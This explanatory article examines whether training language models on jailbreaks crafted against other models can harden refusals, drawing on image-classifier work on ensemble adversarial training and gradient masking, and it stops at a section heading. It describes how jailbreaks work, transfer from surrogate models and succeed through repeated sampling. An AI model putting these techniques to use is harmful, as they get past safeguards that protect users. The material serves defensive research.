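# Can adversarial training on attacks from other models harden language model refusals?

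## Refusals, jailbreaks and adversarial training

A large language model is a neural network that continues text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Companies that offer these models as assistants train them to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with weapons or fraud. A jailbreak is a prompt that a person writes or a program optimises to make the model answer a request it would otherwise refuse.

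Adversarial training is a standard defence in which the developer attacks the model, pairs the attacked inputs with the correct behaviour, and trains on the pairs. The attacks can also come from other models. In image classification, researchers reported in 2017 that adding attacks crafted on other, fixed models to the training data (ensemble adversarial training) made a classifier harder to fool. Developers can try the same method when training a language model to refuse.

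### How a model learns to refuse

Pretraining, in which a model learns to continue text from a very large corpus, does not teach it to refuse harmful requests reliably. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested publicly available intermediate versions of Olmo 3 on SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of harmful requests. The pretrained model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of the requests. Supervised fine-tuning cut this to 3.0%, and the rate was 3.9% after the remaining training stages.

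In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects prompts with example answers and adjusts the network's weights to make those answers probable, token by token. Some of the prompts are harmful and are paired with refusals, but these can be a small share of the training data. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which a training mix with about 5% refusals was often enough to produce safe answers to about 95% of toxic prompts. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on that model, gives a similar proportion for the smaller reasoning version, with roughly 90,000 of the 2.27 million prompts in its training mix (4%) coming from safety collections.

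Next, in preference training, the developer shows the model two answers to one prompt and shifts the weights towards the better one. For safety, the better answer is a refusal. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes two ways to build these pairs. In one, a human-written refusal is the preferred answer and the model's own reply is the rejected one. In the other, the model writes the refusal itself after being instructed to decline.

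Many developers then add reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's grader used to reward a correct decision to comply or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) explains that for GPT-5, OpenAI changed the reward to a safety score multiplied by a helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1. An unsafe answer gets no reward however useful it is, but a refusal that offers a safe alternative can still get a substantial one.

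### Why unfamiliar wording gets through

OpenAI made the change because a trained boundary between requests to answer and requests to refuse proved brittle. Yuan and colleagues give two prompts that ask for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material. OpenAI's o3, a model with refusal training, fully answered the prompt that read like an engineering exercise but refused the one that stated the aim more bluntly.

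*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two explanations for failures of this kind. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model both to follow instructions and to be safe, and a prompt can make these goals conflict, so that refusing means disobeying a harmless-looking instruction. The second is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so the model can understand some inputs, such as requests in an obscure encoding, well enough to answer them without ever having been trained to refuse them.

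Wei and colleagues tested the explanations by building attacks based on them. The attacks succeeded on more than 96% of the harmful prompts they tried against GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, including all 32 in a set based on the developers' own safety tests. Those models are long out of date, but *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) still starts from those explanations, and adds that safety training on limited data tends to overfit to the patterns in that data. If that is right, adding attacks to the training data is an obvious remedy, but its value depends on how far the refusals generalize beyond those attacks.

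### A harmless example

In *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024) trained three small open models never to say the word "purple". Breaking this rule is harmless, and a text search shows whether a model has broken it. They wrote 3,552 questions that invite the word, such as what colour red and blue make, and kept some back for testing. Before preference training, one of the models, Vicuna, avoided the word on 10.9% of the test questions. Afterwards, all three models avoided it on every test question.

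The researchers then ran a program that searches for a string of tokens that, added to the end of a question, makes the reply begin with "Purple". With these strings in place, the trained models avoided the word in at most 3.5% of cases. Training did make the attack harder. Against one model, the search had needed a string of 20 tokens and 100 steps; after training, it needed at least 100 tokens and more than 500 steps.

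The target model is the one that the developer defends and the attacker wants to break. An attacker who cannot run the search on the target may run it on another model, called the source model or surrogate, that anybody can download, and then paste the resulting string into the target. The attack transfers if the string works on the target.

A jailbreak that works on one model can work almost as often on a similarly trained one, even if a different jailbreak works best there. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, gave 75 small pretrained models the same safety training, twice each, and tested the resulting models with 91 attack templates. When two models shared a pretraining run and differed only in the random order of their safety training, the same template worked best on both in 67% of pairs. When they shared the data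 but came from separate pretraining runs, the figure fell to 27%. Yet the prompts that worked most often on one model worked only about 7% less often on a model from a separate run.

### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026), in *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, state the aim of adversarial training for language models as a formula. In slightly simpler notation it reads

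$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\; \max_{\tilde{x} \in \mathcal{A}(x)} \; c_{\theta}(x,\tilde{x})$$

The symbols have the following meanings:

- $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.
- $x$ is a forbidden request, and $\mathbb{E}_{x}$ means an average over such requests.
- $\mathcal{A}(x)$ is the set of all prompts the attacker can build from $x$ without changing its aim, and $\tilde{x}$ is one of them.
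- $c_{\theta}(x,\tilde{x})$ is the chance that the model complies, that is, that its answer to the attacked prompt $\tilde{x}$ gives what the original request $x$ asked for.

The innermost term of the formula is the chance that the model complies with one attacked prompt. The maximum selects the prompt for which that chance is highest. This value is then averaged over all forbidden requests, and the minimum is taken over the model's weights to make that average as small as possible. In the purple example, $x$ is a question about colours, $\mathcal{A}(x)$ is the set of prompts made by adding any string to that question, and $c_{\theta}$ is the chance that "purple" appears in the reply.

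Nobody can solve this exactly, so developers alternate between two approximations. In the inner search they run an attack algorithm against the current model and keep the most damaging prompts. In the outer update they pair each of those prompts with a refusal $\bar{y}$ and change the weights to reduce

$$-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(\bar{y}_t \mid \tilde{x}, \bar{y}_{<t}),$$

where $\bar{y}_t$ is token number $t$ of the refusal and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives it. This makes each token of the refusal more probable given the tokens before it. Then they attack the updated model afresh and go round again.

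The outer update makes one refusal likely, which is only a proxy for the real aim of making every harmful answer unlikely. Akhondzadeh and colleagues found that models trained this way refused far less often when their response was started with the first few words of a compliant answer.

The inner search depends on $\theta$, so the worst prompt for the current weights may be harmless after further training. A developer who trains on attacks from other models removes this dependence by replacing the maximum with a list of prompts that worked well against source models, hoping that they are also close to the worst for the target.

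### From images to text

Researchers developed adversarial training on image classifiers, where the inner search for adversarial inputs is much easier than it is for language models. *Position* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2025), a paper on the state of the field, describes what was lost in the move to language models.

An attacker can change each pixel value in an image by a tiny amount, using the gradient to find the changes that most increase the model's error. Text is made of discrete tokens, so gradients can only help the attacker choose which token swaps to try. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) calls the inner maximisation, the search for the strongest attack, a hard combinatorial problem for this reason. A common algorithm takes 500 steps with 512 queries each to optimise a string of 20 tokens. That is 256,000 queries for one attack, and adversarial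 training needs many attacks in every round. Prompts that people write by hand often work better than these optimised strings.

Jailbreak research also has no agreed limit on what an attacker may change. Image researchers often limit the attacker to shifting each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range, which is too little to change what the picture shows. This rule is artificial, but it defines $\mathcal{A}(x)$ precisely. A jailbreak may add a paragraph, wrap the request in a story or spread it over several turns of conversation. All of these count as attacks, because the developer wants the model to give no harmful answer to any prompt. "Robust to all attacks in the set" then has no precise meaning, because nobody can specify exactly what $\mathcal{A}(x)$ contains.

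Finally, "harmful" has no formal definition, so it is harder to judge whether an attack on a language model succeeded than to check whether an image was mislabeled. Most studies use another language model to judge each answer. Rando and colleagues point out that these judges can also be fooled, and that many of them count any answer other than a refusal as a successful attack, even when its content is harmless.

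Making image models robust to small pixel changes remains a largely unsolved problem after a decade of work, which is a reason for modest expectations about text.

### What the attacker can see

How well anyone can carry out the inner search depends on access to the target. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish three levels:

| Access | What the attacker has | What this allows |
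|---|---|---|
| White-box | Weights, internal states and gradients | Gradient-guided search on the target itself |
| Black-box with output scores | Answers, plus the model's scores for possible tokens | Trial and error, with a measure of how close each attempt came |
| Black-box, text only | Answers | Trial and error on the wording of the replies |

Anyone who downloads an open model has white-box access to it, while a user of a commercial chat service usually sees only text. An attacker can partly make up for this by running a gradient-guided search on a downloaded source model and trying the resulting attack on the chat service. In *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak research, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) therefore allow black-box attackers to use such source models, also called surrogates.

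Testing only with attacks transferred from other models is a weaker test than letting an attacker use the target model's weights. Gradient-guided attacks on the target itself can also mislead the defender, because some defences make the gradients less useful to an attacker without removing the weakness (gradient masking).

### Attack success rate

The usual measure of jailbreaking is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that obtain the forbidden behaviour. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) uses its simplest form, the number of violating answers under attack divided by the number of answers evaluated. The benchmark compares this with the rate for the same requests without an attack, because a model that already answers some of them has not been jailbroken on those.

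Most papers count differently. As Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, observe, the published figure tends to be a share of goals and not of attempts: a request counts as broken if any of several tries succeeds. The number of tries then matters enormously. If each try has an independent chance $p$ of success, the chance of at least one success in $K$ tries is

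$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

If each try has a success probability $p$ of 1%, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 60% for 90 tries and 98% for 392. The figure of 392 comes from a real comparison in which one attack scored 89% with 392 answers per request and another scored 31% with a single answer. Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that we cannot tell from these two scores which attack is better.

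An attacker may be able to get a harmful answer without a jailbreak by repeating the same request many times. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 2, an older open model, 50 unaltered harmful requests. None succeeded in the main benchmark. But when the researchers sampled 100 answers to each request, their stricter judge rated at least one answer harmful for half of the requests.

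The choice of judge can affect an attack's measured success rate more than any other factor. In the same study, an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data had a 96.0% success rate when a program only looked for refusal phrases, but 2.7% when a language model checked whether the answer was specific and convincing. Many of the responses the program counted as successes were translations of the request back into English. More careful judges also differ. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares six widely used judges and notes that they use different definitions of success.

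Using the same judge for every model does not make a comparison fair if the judge's errors differ between models. Chouldechova and colleagues construct a case in which two systems both fail half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on each, yet the measured failure rates are 46% and 60%. This is particularly a problem for adversarial training, which changes the style of a model's answers, so a before-and-after comparison may reflect the effect of style on the judge's ratings.

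### Average and worst case

Evaluators must decide how to combine the success rates of several attacks, even when they have measured each rate perfectly. If nineteen of twenty attacks never work and the other works on 90% of requests, the average success rate is 4.5%, but an attacker who knows which attack to use will succeed on 90% of requests.

Real models come close to this pattern. Latif and colleagues reworded harmful requests in twenty styles. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, complied with 13.1% of the requests in their original wording and 91.5% in the most effective style. They stress that the rate for the most effective style does not predict how often a model fails in ordinary use, and an average over typical prompts is a better measure of that. But an average is the wrong measure for a deliberate attacker, who will not choose a method at random. Working jailbreaks spread on social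 media, so the attacker does not even need to discover the best one.

The strictest version of the measure lets the attacker use a different method for each request and counts a request as broken if any method succeeds. This version is closest to the formula above, which takes the maximum for each request before averaging, but it still falls short because a tester can try only some of the prompts in $\mathcal{A}(x)$. Kim and colleagues conclude that a defence's success against any given attack is only an upper bound on its strength, so a model that withstands every attack tested may still fail against another.

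## Training image classifiers on other models' attacks

Ensemble adversarial training grew out of an attempt to make adversarial training practical on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. Adversarial training needs new attacks for every batch of images, and strong attacks on an image classifier take many gradient calculations. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) used an attack that takes only one gradient calculation.

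### The single-step attack

This attack moves every pixel of an image up or down by the same small amount, choosing the directions that make the classifier favour a particular wrong class:

$$x^{\text{adv}} = x - \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(h(x), y_{LL})\big)$$

- $x$ is the image, a list of pixel values, and $x^{\text{adv}}$ is the attacked version.
- $h$ is the classifier, and $y_{LL}$ is the class that it considers least likely for this image.
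- $L$ is the loss, which is small when the classifier gives the class $y_{LL}$ a high probability.
- $\nabla_x L$ is the gradient, which gives the change in the loss for a tiny increase in each pixel.
- $\operatorname{sign}$ keeps only the direction of each change, +1 or −1.
- $\varepsilon$ is the size of the shift.

Suppose three pixels have the values 120, 45 and 200 on a scale from 0 to 255, their gradients are 0.03, −0.002 and 0.4, and $\varepsilon$ is 16. The attack changes the values to 104, 61 and 184, moving each pixel by 16 regardless of the size of its gradient.

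*Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) introduced attacks that aim for the least likely class because ImageNet has many similar classes. An attack that only pushes away from the correct class may just make the classifier confuse two breeds of sled dog. Aiming for the least likely class produces more serious mistakes, such as taking a dog for an airplane.

The choice also mattered for training. When Kurakin and colleagues trained a classifier on attacks that push away from the correct class, it classified attacked images more accurately (87.0%) than clean ones (76.6%). They thought the classifier had learned to infer the correct label from the pixel changes, because the attack uses that label to compute them. The effect disappeared when they used attacks that push toward the least likely class, which the attack can find without knowing the correct label.

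### Why a classifier's own attacks were not enough

Kurakin and colleagues trained Inception v3, a widely used image classifier, on batches of 32 images. In each batch, they replaced 16 images with attacked versions computed on the classifier in its current state, and gave each attacked image 0.3 times the weight of a clean one. They also varied the shift size $\varepsilon$ at random, because a classifier trained on shifts of one size became robust only to that size.

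The training worked well against the attack it used, raising accuracy at the largest shift from 29.5% to 73.9%. But the training did almost nothing against iterative attacks, which take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each one. The strongest of these reduced the trained classifier's accuracy to 1.5%.

The researchers nevertheless expected some protection against attackers without access to the weights, because strong iterative attacks transferred poorly. They took attacked images that had fooled one classifier and tried them on others. Between 47% and 59% of the single-step images also fooled the second classifier, but only 9% to 15% of those from the strongest iterative attack did. An attacker without the weights would therefore have to rely on single-step attacks, which the classifier seemed to withstand.

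*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) showed that this inference was wrong by testing the same trained classifier with single-step attacks computed on other models. Attacks computed on the classifier itself gave an error rate of 26.6%, but attacks computed on Inception v4, a related model with no defence, gave 36.3%, so the attacker did better without the target's weights. Training had partly taught the classifier to have misleading gradients, a case of gradient masking, and an attacker can avoid them by using another model's gradients.

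### Taking attacks from fixed models

In ordinary adversarial training the same weights determine both the attack and the response to it. The classifier can thus reduce its training loss in two ways: by resisting strong attacks or by making the attack algorithm produce weak ones. Tramèr and colleagues closed off the second way for most of the attacks by computing them on models whose weights never change. Their procedure runs as follows:

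1. Take several classifiers that have already finished training, and freeze their weights.
2. Draw a batch of 16 images with their correct labels.
3. Choose at random which model will supply the attacks for this batch. It is either one of the frozen models or the classifier in training.
4. Replace half of the images with single-step attacks computed on the chosen model, and keep the correct labels.
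5. Update the classifier in training so that it gives all 16 images their correct labels.
6. Draw a new batch, and choose the source of the attacks again.

The researchers trained two versions of Inception v3 this way. The first used two fixed sources, a separately trained Inception v3 and a 50-layer ResNet, a classifier from another family. The second also used Inception ResNet v2, which combines the two designs. The researchers also trained an Inception ResNet v2, with a fixed Inception v3 and a fixed Inception ResNet v2 as sources.

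The method still used some in-loop attacks, which are recomputed on the current state of the model. With two fixed sources, half of all training images were clean, a third carried attacks from the fixed models and a sixth carried attacks computed on the classifier itself. With three fixed sources, the last share fell to an eighth. A developer who trains a language model only on a collection of old jailbreaks therefore goes further than Tramèr and colleagues did on ImageNet, by leaving out in-loop attacks entirely.

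Fixed source models can also save computation. Their weights never change, so a developer can compute their gradients once for the whole training set and reuse them. With two fixed sources, only about one batch in three then needs a new attack calculation. However, Inception v3 took longer to converge, needing 280 passes through the data compared with 187 for ordinary single-step adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues attribute the delay to harder training examples and to smaller batches, which they needed because they did not compute the gradients in advance and had to keep all the models in memory.

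### The guarantee

Tramèr and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect protection against attackers that the classifier has not met. They borrow it from domain adaptation, the study of models that learn from one kind of data and then have to work on another. Here the training data are images attacked through $k$ fixed models, and the new data are images from a future attacker. The bound covers training on the fixed models' attacks alone, though it extends to the full method. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every classifier $h$ in a class $\mathcal{H}$ satisfies

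$$\big|\hat{R}(h) - R^*(h)\big| \;\le\; \operatorname{disc} + 2R_N(\mathcal{H}) + O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{N}}\right)$$

The left-hand side is the gap between performance in training and performance against the future attacker. The terms are these:

- $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of classifiers that training could produce, such as all settings of the weights of one network design.
- $N$ is the number of attacked training images, with an equal share from each fixed model.
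- $\hat{R}(h)$ is the average loss of $h$ on those images.
- $R^*(h)$ is the expected loss of $h$ on the future attacker's images.
- $\operatorname{disc}$, the discrepancy distance, measures how much the future attacker differs from the training attackers.
- $R_N(\mathcal{H})$, the Rademacher complexity, measures how well classifiers in $\mathcal{H}$ can fit purely random labels. It approaches zero as $N$ grows.
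- $\delta$ is the chance that the bound fails because the training images were an unlucky sample. The last term is the allowance for this, and it also shrinks as $N$ grows. The $O$ hides a constant factor.

With enough data, then, only the discrepancy remains. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, introduced this distance, and the version used here is

$$\operatorname{disc} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\;\sup_{h_1,h_2\in\mathcal{H}}\Big|\Pr_{\mathcal{A}_i}[h_1(x)=h_2(x)] - \Pr_{\mathcal{A}^*}[h_1(x)=h_2(x)]\Big|$$

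$\mathcal{A}_i$ stands for the images attacked through fixed model $i$, and $\mathcal{A}^*$ for those of the future attacker. For any two classifiers, we can compare how often they give the same label on $\mathcal{A}_i$ with how often they do so on $\mathcal{A}^*$. Each fixed model's term is the largest difference between these two rates over all pairs of classifiers (the supremum, $\sup$). The distance is the average of these terms over the $k$ fixed models.

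The bound follows from a theorem about training on several sources of data in *Generalization Bounds for Domain Adaptation* (Zhang, Zhang and Ye, 2013). In the paper's general setting, two kinds of data can differ in their inputs, in the correct labels for those inputs, or in both. An attack changes an image but not its correct label, so only the difference in inputs matters here.

A toy example shows how the terms combine. Let $\mathcal{H}$ contain only the classifier we trained and a perfect one, so the two agree exactly when ours is right. Suppose there are two fixed models, and our classifier is right on 90% of the images attacked through the first and 84% of those attacked through the second. Its average training error is then 13%. Suppose also that the two statistical terms add up to 3 percentage points.

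Suppose our classifier is right 80% of the time against a future attacker. The differences in agreement are 90 − 80 = 10 points and 84 − 80 = 4 points, so the discrepancy is their average, 7 points. The bound on our error is 13 + 7 + 3 = 23%, and the true error is 20%. Against a much stronger attacker, our classifier is right only 40% of the time. The differences are then 50 and 44 points, and the discrepancy is 47. The theorem still holds, but the bound is now 63%, which is too high to be useful.

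This is why Tramèr and colleagues, in their informal statement of the theorem, require that the future attacker not be "much stronger" on average than the training attackers. They describe the condition in terms of rankings. A classifier that resists the training attacks better than another should also resist the future attack better. The future attacker does not have to follow the same limit on pixel changes, as long as the discrepancy stays small.

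But a developer cannot check this condition in advance. We could compute the discrepancy in the toy case only because we already knew how the classifier would perform against the future attacker. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) makes a related criticism of the theorem of Zhang and colleagues, calling its application "quite uninformative in practice" because it needs labelled data from the new setting. The problem is worse for large networks, because the supremum covers every pair of classifiers that the network design allows, and a flexible design probably allows some pair that agrees on the training attacks but disagrees on many new ones. The discrepancy could then be large even for an unremarkable attacker.

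The theorem therefore describes when ensemble adversarial training should work, but a developer cannot use it to show that a particular model is safe. Tramèr and colleagues thought stronger guarantees were not feasible for ImageNet at the time and relied on experiments.

### Results on ImageNet

The test attacks came from three models that had supplied no training attacks: Inception v4, an older version of ResNet with 50 layers, and a 101-layer ResNet. Running five attack algorithms on each model, and on all three together, produced 20 attacks. The table gives error rates in percent. "Worst black-box" is each classifier's highest error rate under any of the 20 attacks, which could shift pixel values by up to 16/256 of their range.

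| Classifier and training | Clean images | Single-step attack on itself | Worst black-box |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Inception v3, undefended | 22.0 | 69.6 | 51.2 |
| Inception v3, own attacks only | 22.0 | 26.6 | 40.8 |
| Inception v3, two fixed sources | 23.6 | 30.0 | 34.0 |
| Inception v3, three fixed sources | 24.2 | 43.3 | 33.4 |
| Inception ResNet v2, undefended | 19.6 | 50.7 | 44.4 |
| Inception ResNet v2, own attacks only | 19.8 | 21.4 | 34.5 |
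| Inception ResNet v2, two fixed sources | 20.2 | 26.0 | 27.0 |

The best result is for Inception ResNet v2, whose worst black-box error falls from 44.4% without a defence to 34.5% with ordinary single-step adversarial training and 27.0% with fixed sources. These figures include the classifier's error on clean images, which is about 20%. Beyond this clean error, the attacks add 24.8 points for the undefended model, 14.7 for the one trained on its own attacks and 6.8 for the one trained with fixed sources. Training with fixed sources raised the clean error by under one point for this model and about two for Inception v3.

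Adding a third fixed source reduced the worst black-box error of Inception v3 only from 34.0% to 33.4%, and with 10,000 test images each figure has a margin of error of about 0.9 points. The error under single-step attacks on the classifier itself rose from 30.0% to 43.3%, because fewer of the training attacks came from that classifier. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that the main benefit comes from decoupling the attacks from the model being trained, and that greater diversity helps only marginally.

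The ImageNet experiments do not fully separate the two, however. Going from a classifier's own attacks to two fixed sources changes both the decoupling and the diversity at once. A smaller experiment on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, comes closer, because there the researchers also tried a single fixed source of the same design as the classifier in training. Worst black-box errors for the four designs were:

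| Design | Own attacks only | One fixed source | Three fixed sources |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 10.8% | 6.6% | 6.5% |
| B | 8.9% | 6.8% | 8.8% |
| C | 29.3% | 17.2% | 14.5% |
| D | 32.5% | 38.6% | 29.8% |

One fixed source produced most of the gain in designs A and C, which supports the researchers' view. But it made the classifier worse in design D, where only the version with three sources improved on ordinary adversarial training.

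The held-out models in the ImageNet test were not used to generate training attacks, but they came from the same families as the models that were. The most damaging attacks were also single-step and closely related to the one used in training. So the experiment mostly shows that robustness carries over to new source models, and it provides much less evidence about new kinds of attack.

Ensemble adversarial training did not make classifiers robust to iterative attacks by someone with their weights. Error rates were similar to those of Kurakin and colleagues' classifier, which iterative attacks defeated almost completely. Tramèr and colleagues argued that a black-box attacker could exploit this weakness only if iterative attacks transferred reliably, which they did not in 2017. More reliable transfer attacks soon followed, and Tramèr and colleagues report in a note added in 2020 that one of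 them cut the accuracy of their best ImageNet model to 22%.

### The NIPS 2017 competition

A competition at NIPS, a large machine learning conference, tested the method under conditions its inventors did not design. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes the rules. Some teams submitted programs that attack images, others submitted classifiers, and the organisers ran every attack against every classifier. The attackers could not query the classifiers they faced. For each group of 100 images, the organisers set the largest allowed pixel shift at random to 4, 8, 12 or 16 out of 255. A defence's score was essentially its average accuracy over all attacks.

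Tramèr and colleagues' Inception ResNet v2 ranked first among 70 defences in the first development round, scoring 95.3% to the runner-up's 89.9%. The images were easy, and the model scored 97.9% on them without any attack. The team then released the model publicly, so attackers could use its weights and other teams could build on it.

In the final round, 107 defences faced 156 attacks on 5,000 secret images. The released model, entered unchanged as a baseline, came 56th.

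| Defence | Rank | Average accuracy | Accuracy under its worst attack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Denoising network in front of the classifier | 1 | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| Released model, with random resizing and padding of the image | 2 | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| Released model, with random perturbation of the image | 24 | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| Released model alone | 56 | 77.3% | 1.9% |

The release was probably an important reason for the drop, but the attacks also improved from round to round. The winning attack combined gradients from four ordinary classifiers and four adversarially trained ones, three of which Tramèr and colleagues had trained with fixed source models. An attacker who can download a defended model can use it as a source model too.

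Sangxia Huang, who came second in both attack tracks, crafted attacks on seven classifiers, including the released Inception ResNet v2, and then tested them on two defended models that were not among the seven, the versions of Inception v3 from the ImageNet table. The attacks fooled the version with two fixed sources 62.8% of the time and the version with three 58.1% of the time, compared with 91.7% for an undefended Inception v4. Training on other models' attacks still helped, but the defended models' error rates were far above the worst black-box rates that Tramèr and colleagues had measured, 34.0% and 33.4%.

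The winning defence also learned from attacks on other models. Its designers attacked 20,000 images through many classifiers and combinations of classifiers, then trained a network to remove the attacks' changes before an image reached the classifier. The defence did best on average, but one attack brought it down to 11.8%. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) reports that a basic attack crafted on four ordinary classifiers at once succeeded against it 63.0% of the time.

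As Tramèr and colleagues point out, defences built on their model did better in the worst case than the winner. These defences, the second- and 24th-placed entries, also changed the image at random before classifying it. The released model alone had a worst-case accuracy of 1.9%, so the competition cannot show that ensemble adversarial training by itself protects against the worst attack once attackers have the weights.

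### The argument for language models

The case for applying the same method to refusals rests on four premises:

1. Transfer: jailbreaks crafted on source models also work on the target model often enough to be good training examples.
2. Decoupling: because the target's weights do not affect the training attacks, the target cannot appear robust merely by making those attacks weak.
3. Coverage: attacks from a few source models are varied enough that the resulting refusals also hold against attackers who use other models or other methods.
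4. Low cost: the developer can collect the attacks once and reuse them, and the trained model remains about as useful on harmless requests.

If jailbreaks rarely transfer between models, those crafted on other models are poor substitutes for the worst attacks on the target model, but they are also of little use to an attacker without access to the target. Training on them can help most when transfer is common, which is also when such an attacker can gain most from using them.

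Decoupling is the idea best supported by the image experiments, but it prevents only one kind of failure. A model can still learn to recognise a fixed collection of attacks without becoming any more resistant to others, much as the classifier of Kurakin and colleagues learned to infer labels from the attack pattern.

The range of attacks covered in training matters more for language models than it did for image classifiers. Tramèr and colleagues could limit every attacker to small pixel changes, and better attacks soon appeared even within that limit. Jailbreaks have no such limit, so a future attacker has many more ways to be "much stronger" than the attackers used in training.

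Reusing old attacks could save more computation for text than for images, because optimising a jailbreak takes far more computation than a single-step attack on an image. The effect on ordinary use is harder to predict from image results, because a language model that learns to refuse more jailbreaks may also refuse more harmless requests.

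## Gradient masking and how it imitates robustness

An attack algorithm can fail against a model because no successful attack exists within the attacker's limits, which makes the model robust, or because one exists and the algorithm misses it. Gradient masking is a common reason for missing it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) uses the term for defences that leave an attacker without useful gradients. The measured attack success rate is low in both cases, so a low rate alone does not show that a model is robust.

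### Two ways to lower the training loss

Adversarial training with a single-step attack can lead to either outcome. For a classifier $h$ and an image $x$ with the correct label $y$, define two quantities:

$$S_h = L\big(h(x^{\text{adv}}), y\big), \qquad M_h = \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(h(x'), y\big)$$

$S_h$ is the loss on the image that the single-step attack produces. $M_h$ is the highest loss on any image $x'$ that the attacker could produce by shifting each pixel by at most $\varepsilon$. The attack's output is one of those images, so $S_h$ is never larger than $M_h$, and we can write

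$$S_h = M_h - (M_h - S_h).$$

The developer wants a small $M_h$, but training can only target $S_h$, because measuring $M_h$ would take a perfect attack. Training can reduce $S_h$ by reducing $M_h$, so that no allowed change does much harm. It can also leave $M_h$ large and widen the gap $M_h - S_h$, so that the attack algorithm misses the harmful changes. Once $S_h$ is close to zero, there is almost nothing left for training to reduce, even if $M_h$ is still large.

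Tramèr and colleagues call the solution with the wide gap a degenerate minimum, and argue that a flexible enough network can reach either this minimum or the robust one. They compare it to reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its stated objective in a way its designer did not intend.

A toy example shows how little the classifier has to change. Suppose an image has a single pixel, which the attacker may shift by up to 16. The loss is 0 at the original value, 0 at +16 and 5 at −16. The attack measures the slope of the loss at the original value and moves 16 in the uphill direction. At first the loss rises steadily towards −16, so the attack finds the loss of 5. If training then adds a tiny bump to the loss just above the original value, the uphill direction reverses and the attack moves to +16, where the loss is 0. The training loss is now 0, but the classifier is as easy to fool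 as before because a shift of −16 still gives a loss of 5.

This differs from memorising what the training attacks look like. A classifier that had only memorised them would still have ordinary gradients, so attacks computed on it should fool other models as often as before. Tramèr and colleagues found instead that training had made the attack algorithm itself work less well. Single-step attacks computed on an ordinary Inception v3 caused an error rate of 39.2% on the undefended Inception v4, compared with 31.1% for those computed on the adversarially trained Inception v3.

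### A random step before the gradient step

If the misleading gradients exist only close to the original image, an attacker can escape them by moving away before measuring the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues built an attack that does this:

$$x' = x + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}(z), \qquad x^{\text{adv}} = x' - (\varepsilon - \alpha)\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{x'} L(h(x'), y_{LL})\big)$$

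Here $z$ is a list of random numbers, one for each pixel, each equally likely to be positive or negative. The attack first shifts every pixel up or down at random by $\alpha$, then calculates the gradient at the new image $x'$ and takes an ordinary step of size $\varepsilon - \alpha$ towards the least likely class $y_{LL}$. With $\varepsilon$ at 16 and $\alpha$ at 8, no pixel moves by more than 16, and the attack still needs only one gradient calculation.

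In the one-pixel example, a random step of 8 moves the attack past the bump. If the step is downward, the attack then follows the slope from −8 to −16, where the loss is 5.

The table gives error rates in percent on 10,000 ImageNet test images. The last column is for an attack that uses two gradient steps and no random step.

| Classifier and training | One gradient step | Random step, then gradient step | Two gradient steps |
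|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Inception v3, undefended | 69.6 | 80.0 | 86.3 |
| Inception v3, own attacks only | 26.6 | 64.8 | 58.3 |
| Inception ResNet v2, undefended | 50.7 | 56.3 | 69.9 |
| Inception ResNet v2, own attacks only | 21.4 | 37.5 | 41.6 |

The random step uses no information about the classifier, yet it raised the error rate of the adversarially trained Inception v3 by 38 points, compared with 10 points for the undefended version. On the adversarially trained version, it raised the error rate more than an extra gradient step did, so the gradient at the original image was a worse guide than a random direction. Masking was milder in Inception ResNet v2, where an extra gradient step still raised the error rate more than the random step did.

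After adversarial training, the average gradient of Inception v3 was larger (0.17, up from 0.10) but pointed the wrong way. A very flat loss around each image would also make gradients uninformative, but the increase in size rules that out here. Tramèr and colleagues compared the directions of the single-step attack and a multi-step attack, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The score fell from 0.13 to 0.02 after adversarial training.

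Adding the random step to the training attack does not solve the problem. When Tramèr and colleagues trained a handwritten-digit classifier this way, it correctly classified more than 90% of images under the randomised attack but only 18.0% under a 20-step iterative attack.

### How much of the maximum the attack finds

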